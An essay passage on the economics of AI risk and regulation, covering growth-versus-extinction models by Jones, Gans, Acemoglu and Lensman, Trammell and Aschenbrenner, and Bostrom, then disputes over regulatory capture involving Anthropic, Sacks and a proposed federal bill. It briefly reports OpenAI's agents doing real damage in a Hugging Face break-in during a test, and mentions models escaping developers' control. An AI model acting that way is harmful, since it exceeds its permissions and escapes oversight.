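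Costs that every firm must pay regardless of its size or the harm it does, such as legal advice on GDPR, discourage small experiments most, even when each rule is cheap for a large company. A charge that rises with the harm a firm does, such as a carbon price, costs clean firms little and gives polluting firms a reason to invent cleaner methods. Such a charge works only where officials can measure the harm as it happens, which they can do for smoke but not for the chance of a disaster.

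The benefits of rules against rare disasters remain almost unmeasured. The United States has had one serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant, Three Mile Island, and it released little radiation. One accident is too few to tell whether strict rules prevented others or the plants would have been safe enough without many of the rules. The people a rule saves by preventing an accident are as hard to count as the patients a delayed drug would have saved.

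## How much risk is faster progress worth?

Faster progress in AI could save many lives, but an AI disaster could end even more. Several economists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have weighed these possibilities using simple models. The models show which policy follows from a given guess about the danger, but they can't establish how dangerous AI is.

### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls it "a form of murder" when people die because somebody prevented the AI that would have saved them. His examples include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. The charge depends on three factual premises: that AI would save those lives, that the restriction in question delays it, and that the delay prevents no comparable loss.

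AI will very plausibly save many lives. But a chemist who uses it to find a promising drug still has to test the drug on patients, so holding back a new model for six months may delay the cure by less than that. How much a rule delays progress also depends on what it covers. Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. That year's best-known proposal, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a pause of at least six months only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That limit answers only part of Andreessen's charge that slowing AI would cause deaths, because a model that the pause prevented might have been the one that helped the chemist.

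Fortune also asked about the lives that AI might end. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a six-month pause delays, by six months, an AI that would prevent a tenth of all deaths. About 3 million people then die whom the AI would have saved. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the pause saves as many lives on average as it loses if it also lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 2,700. If the AI would prevent every death, the pause has to lower the chance by about 1 in 270. Andreessen's conclusion therefore assumes that slowing down would barely affect the risk, and the manifesto contains no argument for that.

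"Murder" is the wrong word in any case, because regulators don't intend to kill anyone. But a government that forbids a willing company to build a cure resembles a bystander who holds back a rescuer, which most people think is worse than not attempting a rescue. If the three premises were true, supporters of the rule would deserve serious blame.

### Forty years or four and a half

The economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a society runs an advanced AI for T years and then switches it off. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everybody. If the society survives, it keeps its higher living standard forever and faces no further danger. Jones treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, so the "years" measure how much the society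 uses the AI and are not a forecast.

The society should choose T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c)

where the first term is the chance of survival and u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consumption c. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is the expected loss from one more year of danger, and the right side is the gain from one more year of growth. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is now about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so eventually another year of growth is no longer worth the danger.

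Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The society should stop when v reaches 0.10 ÷ 0.01, or 10. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v rises by 0.10 a year. It therefore reaches 10 after

T = 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 40 years

By then people consume 55 times as much as they do now, and the chance that everyone has died is about one in three (1 − e^(−0.4)).

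Relative risk aversion measures how fast extra consumption loses value, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, and consumption c is 1 today, utility is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1. Consumption must rise by 57 percent for v to reach 10, which takes about 4.5 years and carries a risk of about 4 percent. These results match those Jones reports.

The large difference comes from how much utility great wealth adds. When risk aversion is 2, a person's utility today is 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Hardly anyone would take a large chance of losing 6 to gain at most 1. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling, so enough growth can make up for almost any risk of death. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature assumes a risk aversion above 1. But economists infer such numbers from choices about ordinary amounts of money, and nobody has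 observed how people value consuming 55 times as much.

The answer is also very sensitive to the annual risk. At 2 percent a year, the society should never switch the AI on, because 0.10 ÷ 0.02 is only 5 and v is already 6. It should use the AI only if the risk is below about 1.7 percent a year. Below that limit, under logarithmic utility, a safer AI oddly leads to a higher total chance of extinction, because the society should run it for much longer. At half a percent a year, the formula gives 140 years of use and about a 50 percent chance of extinction.

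### What longer lives change

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. When a society adopts the AI, there is some probability that everyone dies. Otherwise, growth is permanently faster. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking, both with today's death rate of about 1 percent a year and with an AI that halves it, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. He also considered an extreme case, a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite.

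| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When risk aversion is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk is worth taking, but longer lives change it a great deal. Extra consumption loses value as people get more of it, while extra years of life do not. Extinction also takes away years of life, so the gain and the loss are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". This helps the techno-optimists, whose best argument for accepting danger is medicine rather than growth. It also gives them more to prove, because an AI that made everyone rich without curing much would justify only a small risk.

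Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the singularity case with a risk aversion of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy a longer future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in the code behind his results on pauses, and said the corrected code showed that some pause was best for certain values. Jones says that a society might do best to wait while the risk is still falling. His model therefore applies to a choice between using AI now and never using it, while most real proposals concern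 when to use it and under what conditions.

### Do people have to use AI to learn what is wrong with it?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns about the danger over time. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that students learn less.

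A sector should switch once

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × (all later losses if the sector gets stuck)

where μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the chance that a harm which exists will show itself in a given year, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In their illustration μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent, so a sector that adopts at the beginning has a 0.5 percent chance of getting stuck in the first year. Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. After 20 such years μ has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

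In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the sectors where a failure would do the least damage should adopt a new technology first and the most dangerous ones last. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, it should take about 40 years to reach the whole economy. If it improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption here, the reverse of what a techno-optimist would expect. This is because the model assumes that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a technology that improves faster also does more harm once a sector is stuck with it. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

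The 60-year figure also depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. The model discounts the future by 4 percent a year, so damage that grows by 3.8 percent a year loses very little present value from one year to the next. The present value of a permanent loss is 500 times the first year's loss, compared with about 71 times when growth is 2.6 percent. The model doesn't work if the new technology's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, so it could not handle the 10 percent growth in Jones's example. The argument for going slowly where damage is large and permanent is sounder than the argument for any particular number of decades.

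Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left to themselves adopt a new technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. They may even adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-made disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. A tax on each sector's use of the technology could correct this if officials knew enough to set it. If they knew less, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it had a longer record.

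The Toronto economist Joshua Gans thought this result depended on how people learn about harms. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), he points out that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence of harm appears at the same rate no matter how few people use the technology. He calls this "lab learning". His own model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so people learn nothing if everyone waits to adopt it.

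Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. A society that thinks there is a 35 percent chance of harm can expect to lose 0.4 in the first period if everyone adopts AI, since 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. By the end of that period, it knows whether AI is harmful and stops using it if so. The 65 percent chance that it can continue safely is worth 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59, which is more than the expected loss of 0.4, so the experiment is worthwhile.

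The result changes if adoption is irreversible. The table uses the same numbers to show the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn anything | If use reveals harm and society can go back | If use reveals harm and society can't go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | all | all | 69% |
| 26% | none | all | 47% |
| 35% | none | all | none |

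(These figures come from solving the model directly. The general solutions in Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips that don't affect the direction of his results.) When society can't reverse adoption, the chance to learn makes an optimist more careful and can make a moderate pessimist willing to try a little. Gans's case for full speed therefore holds only if adoption is both reversible and informative. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), he accepts that the consequences of AI will probably be hard to reverse, and recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

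The economists disagree mainly about whether people can discover a harm without using the technology widely, and the answer varies with the harm. Before the public gets access to a model, experts can test whether it will help someone make a pathogen, but they can't find out in a laboratory how ten years of chatbots will affect children's writing. Gans accepts that testing in advance works well for medicines and buildings, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that a society might learn things from limited early use that it wouldn't learn by waiting. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly into either category, because OpenAI's agents revealed a danger during a test, before any release, but did real damage in the process.

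Neither paper is about extinction. In Gans's model, society survives its mistake and uses what it has learned in the next period. He sets catastrophic risk aside as a worry about future artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Techno-optimists therefore can't fairly cite his result against precautions aimed at that danger.

### Hurrying through the dangerous years

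In Jones's model, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's, people can be perfectly safe by keeping the technology they have. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop this assumption. If existing weapons and laboratories already endanger civilisation a little each year, keeping the same technology prolongs the danger indefinitely. Even if the risk were only 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting another thousand years.

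In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, so humanity passes through a series of states, some more dangerous than others. The total danger is the sum over all states of the risk in each multiplied by the time spent there. If the risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually, however fast progress is. If it does eventually fall, faster progress shortens the time spent in the dangerous states. Either way, faster progress does not reduce the chance of long-term survival, even if it raises the risk for a while.

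*AI acceleration*, from Pethokoukis's newsletter, applies this to AI. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, finishing them in five years instead of 20 cuts the period of risk to a quarter. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe falls from about 18 percent to about 5 percent.

But the danger may come from the steps themselves. If each of the ten has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at any speed, the total risk is about 10 percent whether they take five years or 20. If hurrying doubles the danger of each step, because engineers have less time to test, the total rises to about 18 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and accept that faster progress can then raise or lower the overall risk. This kind is more worrying for AI, because building a model that its developers can't control is dangerous however quickly they move on to the next,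 while the danger of a criminal misusing an available model lasts only as long as that model is the best one around.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other argument is that richer people buy more safety. Someone short of food may accept a dangerous factory nearby, while a rich neighbour would pay to have it made safe. The yearly risk could then rise at first and later fall. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rose and then fell as countries developed. Jones reasons similarly that life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption as people grow richer.

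The model assumes that a planner turns this greater willingness to pay into protection by giving up some consumption for safety, for instance by banning dangerous methods of production or paying to detect new diseases. The optimistic result therefore depends on a government that regulates more strictly as the country gets richer, which makes it awkward for people who want the state to stay out to cite. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early version, objected that countries build dangerous weapons out of fear of their rivals, however rich they are. If the same fear drives AI development, growth will not make anyone more careful.

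The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the early model for a different reason, outlined in *Summary*. That version tied risk to consumption, but the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner later tied risk to technology, which they believe answers his objection. They also describe a case in which acceleration is fatal, because protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology can be sped up. In one version of this example, humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly, and no chance if it grows fast enough to outpace the protective measures.

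The main result of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) is about speeding up all technology together, so it offers little support for speeding up AI while research on controlling it falls behind. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner had warned that a catastrophe might be impossible to avoid if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research became steadily less productive. The 2025 version is also more guarded about speed. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high", which still allows for a rate that is too high.

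A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* points out that stopping could be better if the risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose that today's risk is 0.01 percent a year and that getting past the peak carries a total risk of 20 percent. A society that stood still would take more than 2,000 years to accumulate that much risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would still be right over an infinite time horizon, but a government might reasonably spend some of those centuries looking for a safer route.

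### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has supplied both camps with arguments. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he estimated that every second's delay in settling the local group of galaxy clusters loses about 100 trillion potential lives, counting only biological humans. Despite this loss, he concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction wastes all of it. For a utilitarian who counts possible people equally with actual ones, he wrote, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

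The 2003 paper noted that someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry, since they will die if the technology comes too late. In 2026 Bostrom developed that thought in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", a working paper about AI far more capable than any human. Building it, he argues, is less like playing Russian roulette than like having a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. The disease is ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. On life expectancy alone, the gamble is worthwhile at any risk of death up to

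1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent

This is Jones's point about longer lives taken much further. By the same formula, a doubled lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 percent, and a lifespan 35 times as long would justify almost any risk. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could stop ageing, or how long that would take. Ordinary medical research might lengthen lives without superintelligence, and people who declined the operation could then expect more than 40 years.

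People willing to accept a high risk may still benefit from waiting, as a patient who needs a dangerous operation might wait a month for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research lowers the risk over time, and for many parameter values the best course is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes late because researchers can probably learn more about controlling a system once they have one to study. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

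Some rough arithmetic shows how quickly the research must reduce the risk to justify a delay. About 0.7 percent of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would save everyone who lived to see it, but has a 20 percent chance of killing everybody, a year's delay would, in expectation, deprive about 0.6 percent of people now alive of a very long life. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. Lowering the risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of a little under two years. "Astronomical Waste" puts the figure at 10 million years, almost entirely because it counts people who don't yet exist.

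### Guesses, consent and future people

None of these writers has measured the risk. Jones calls his own values "completely made up". Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10 percent, and doubled that figure to include lesser disasters. Such guesses matter a great deal because, in Jones's logarithmic case, the best policy changes from 40 years of AI to none as the yearly risk rises from 1 to 2 percent.

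That objection applies to everyone, since supporters of full speed are also relying on a guess. The uncertainty is a reason to use the models in reverse, to find how large the risk would have to be for a policy to make sense. People who could never agree on the probability of extinction may still agree that it is above or below a certain limit. The uncertainty also makes research on the risk valuable, because a better estimate could change the decision.

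Consent is harder to deal with, because Bostrom's patient risks only their own life by choosing the operation, while a company that builds a superintelligence chooses for everybody. People also have good reasons to choose differently, which an average over the whole population hides. In Jones's first model with a risk aversion of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth, someone with the average up to 1.7 percent, and someone with twice the average less than 0.8 percent. Older people also have reason to accept more risk. If AI would add 20 years to every life, a person with 15 years left gains by accepting a risk of up to 57 percent, but a person with 60 years left should refuse anything above 25 percent.

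Libertarians who start from rights should find this objection especially serious, since they hold that good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient. Techno-optimists can reply that a dying person also didn't consent to a ban on research that might save them. This is a fair complaint about interference, but the two cases aren't equal, since nobody normally has a right to a cure that can be produced only by endangering everyone else.

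How much to value future people is a moral question that measurement can't settle. Jones assumes that a 10 percent chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He admits that many people see a difference. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could have children and rebuild, while extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Someone who thinks this loss matters should accept much less risk than Jones's tables allow, unless AI would also greatly lengthen later lives. Those who believe that failing to create a person wrongs nobody can ignore the loss, and will want to move much faster.

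### What each policy requires

A person can want to build advanced AI as fast as possible without thinking it is safe. They might believe that the risk of extinction is well below 1 percent. Or they might accept a higher risk because they believe that AI will soon make lives vastly longer, that only people now alive count, and that another year of safety research would achieve almost nothing. The case is much weaker for someone who expects AI to make people richer but not to make them live much longer, unless they also think that extra wealth stays valuable almost no matter how rich people become.

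Releasing AI in stages and correcting mistakes makes sense if limited use reveals most dangers and people can still withdraw the product. Both conditions are easy to believe about a tutoring program but hard to believe about a model that can copy itself to other computers. Acemoglu and Lensman's slower policy, which keeps AI out of the most dangerous uses the longest, depends instead on evidence building up while few people use AI for those purposes, and on officials being able to identify those uses.

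Supporters of a pause of a few years need to believe that researchers would use the time well. On the rough figures above, each year of the pause would have to cut a 20 percent risk by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile to someone who counts only the living, and by far less for someone who also counts future generations. Supporters must also believe that the world would be fairly safe during the pause.

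A permanent ban requires much stronger assumptions. Its supporters must believe either that AI can never be made safe enough or that humanity can do without it forever. They must also believe that existing dangers won't destroy a civilisation that has stopped developing. "Astronomical Waste" doesn't support their position, because a civilisation that never develops further loses nearly all of the future that Bostrom wanted to protect.

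Whether most of these policies are worthwhile depends mainly on how much a year of delay lowers the danger. Jones's model doesn't include this quantity, and Bostrom had to assume a value for it. Safety researchers could try to estimate it by recording how quickly they find and fix the ways models escape their controls, and whether the fixes still work on the next model.

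## Do AI rules protect the largest companies from competition?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. If he was right, large AI developers who ask for safety rules may be seeking protection from competitors. The models that weigh growth against extinction mostly assume instead that the government regulates for the public's benefit.

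### How an industry gains from rules

Stigler argued that concentrated industries have an advantage in politics. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $5 a year and four companies share the money. No household loses enough to bother learning about the rule, while each company gains $125 million a year and will gladly pay for lobbyists. Four companies can also organise more easily than 4,000, because each gets a large share of the gain and can see whether the others are contributing. Concentrated industries often want control over entry more than they want a subsidy, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who will share it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since Congress created the board in 1938.

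The airlines' later history limits his argument. After deregulation in 1978, dozens of new airlines entered the market under the safety rules that remained. The board had protected the old airlines through its power to turn away newcomers, even those whose planes were safe.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South had moral reasons for wanting the law to close liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers wanted the same law because it removed their legal competition for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it, and the bootleggers could quietly give politicians money, without the two groups having to meet or like each other.

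A rule's design often reflects the bootleggers' influence. Environmentalists and eastern coal producers, whose coal was high in sulphur, both supported the American law that made new coal plants install scrubbers. Plants could have cut pollution by burning cleaner western coal, but once they had to buy scrubbers anyway, they had less reason to switch.

Large firms can also gain from a rule because complying often costs about the same whatever a firm's size. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on tests and reports. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 25 percent for a start-up that takes in $20 million. The large company may even profit from the law. If the law keeps out newcomers who would have taken 1 percent of its sales, the company keeps $100 million in revenue. At a profit margin of 20 percent, that is $20 million in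 profit, four times what the company spends on complying.

### From bootleggers to a "DMV for AI"

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The next month, Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulators set up a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source software. He warned that the bootleggers usually win. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he also has money at stake.

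David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in a post on X on 14 October 2025, replying to Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders. He also claimed that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. That answers the charge well for start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but not for those that want to train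 competing models.

The dispute grew in 2026 over a proposed oversight body. On 14 July, according to Lawfare, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms that writes rules for the firms and inspects them under a federal agency's supervision. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

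In a mid-August X post, Sacks called it "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his argument that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead without the same constraints. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) summarises a podcast episode of 21 August in which Sacks attacked the plan again. The conservative site Freedom Bunker quotes a longer version of the argument, in which he calls the "self" in "self-regulatory" a "total fig leaf" for a new government agency and predicts that it will become "pure regulatory capture".

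Some supporters of regulation worry instead about letting the industry regulate itself. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Stigler's theory fits this complaint better, because firms that pay for a regulator and help write its rules can easily keep competitors out. FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. The number of brokerage firms it oversees fell from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023, and small brokers complain about the cost of its rules. But a financial crisis and the collapse of trading commissions also drove firms out during that period, so the fall can't be blamed on FINRA alone.

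Making developers wait to release new models could help or hurt the largest ones. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell would lose $30 million during a three-month wait, while a large company could keep selling its previous model. But the wait gives competitors time to catch up with whoever has the best new model. The effect depends on whether every developer has to wait or only the leading ones.

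### A slowdown that needs an antitrust exemption

In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Vice President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that this came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. In February 2025 he had told a Paris summit that when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, people should ask whether they would benefit the public or the incumbent.

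Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman on X on 13 September that their companies have a duopoly on the most capable models and can slow down whenever they like (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He told them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, writing at Townhall, argues that a coordinated slowdown would hold back competitors and prop up the duopoly.

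The antitrust request deserves more suspicion than a call for safety tests. Companies that agree to release better products less often are restricting what their customers pay for, as cartels do. But Sacks's advice leaves out why they might want an agreement. If a company would lose customers by slowing down while its rival carries on, both may keep racing even though each would prefer that both slow down. An antitrust exemption that covered only safety delays, had a fixed end date, and required a public official to supervise the delays would partly address both concerns.

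Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat on its own. TechRadar had complained in September that no company had named a model it would delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, though outsiders can't easily tell how much it hurt the company.

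### Does the record look like capture?

Capture theory predicts that large firms will lobby for a rule, the rule will burden their competitors, and fewer new firms will then enter the market. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School complain that writers often diagnose capture on much less evidence. They argue that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and plausibly caused it.

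The lobbying record is mixed.

| Measure | Large AI companies in favour | Large AI companies against |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, safety duties for the largest models (2024; the governor vetoed it) | Elon Musk, owner of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws (2025; the Senate removed it from a larger bill) | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, through lobbyists | Anthropic |
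| California's SB 53, safety plans and incident reports (2025; now law) | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
| European code of practice for general-purpose models (2025; voluntary) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it; xAI signed the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign |

Most of the biggest companies apparently did not see safety rules as serving their interests, which weakens the charge that the rules are a scheme by those companies. A more careful version of the charge concerns only Anthropic. It already published safety plans and tested its models, so a law requiring these things would cost it less than a rival that did not already do them. This is plausible, but the law would then mainly hurt companies such as Meta and xAI, rather than the start-ups that Sacks had accused Anthropic of damaging.

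His claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the wave of state laws is harder to believe. Many of that year's state AI bills dealt with topics like deepfakes and chatbots for children, and Anthropic had endorsed very few of them.

The evidence that safety laws burden small competitors is also weak. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic was already above that threshold when it endorsed the bill. Small firms have better grounds to complain about laws such as Colorado's 2024 act, which imposed duties on businesses that used AI to make decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The act gave only partial relief to those with fewer than 50 employees.

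It is too early to know whether these laws keep new companies out of the market, since SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. The duopoly Sacks describes arose while the United States had almost no binding federal rules on AI, so regulation can't be the main cause. In Kahn's report, Amodei attributes it to the enormous amount of computing power needed to train and run powerful models. Still, a rule can increase concentration even if no large company wanted the rule. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied which outside companies websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these companies for visitors in the EU. The websites were more likely to keep Google and Facebook, and concentration rose by 17 percent. Most of the change faded within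 the year, but it lasted in advertising.

A rule can be good even if the companies lobbying for it stand to profit. A fire-extinguisher company that lobbies for extinguishers in schools is serving its own interests, but the extinguishers still make children safer. The company's motive is a reason to check whether the rule requires more extinguishers than schools need. Kahn argues that safety rules and competition often coexist, since San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food inspections. The comparison shows that regulation need not create a monopoly, but it is little help in estimating how much AI rules would cost a small company, because a kitchen inspection is far cheaper than testing a frontier model.

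### Capture by weakening the rules

Companies can also gain from a law that is weaker than the public wants, or from one that blocks other laws. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture". The investors and technology companies that campaign against state AI laws, and spend heavily on elections, stand to profit if they succeed, just as Anthropic might profit from rules. Sacks's background as a venture capitalist doesn't refute his arguments either.

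Anthropic faced an accusation of this second kind in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal AI bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would require the largest developers to submit to independent evaluation and report serious incidents. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes its limits on the government:

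- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or escape from its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to stop the model, and no other federal agency could halt one independently.
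- The bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents.

Safety advocates strongly criticized the draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says it looks like business interests winning out over safety, and arguably makes it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces milder comments from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. Bullock calls the draft a "pretty reasonable" bill that is weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, the competing House bill. He adds that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit shutdown powers if they feared that a president would abuse them.

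Anthropic had reason for that fear, because in June the administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Requiring a judge's approval would protect Anthropic's revenue, but it is also the kind of limit on officials that classical liberals usually demand. The draft's proposal to override state laws is harder to defend, because it offered little federal rule-making in exchange.

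Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company wanted preemption to be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the draft left states in charge of child protection and ordinary liability. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. After Amodei proposed much stricter rules in November, Sacks asked whether Amodei was unaware of what his own lobbyists had been pushing for, and said the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious".

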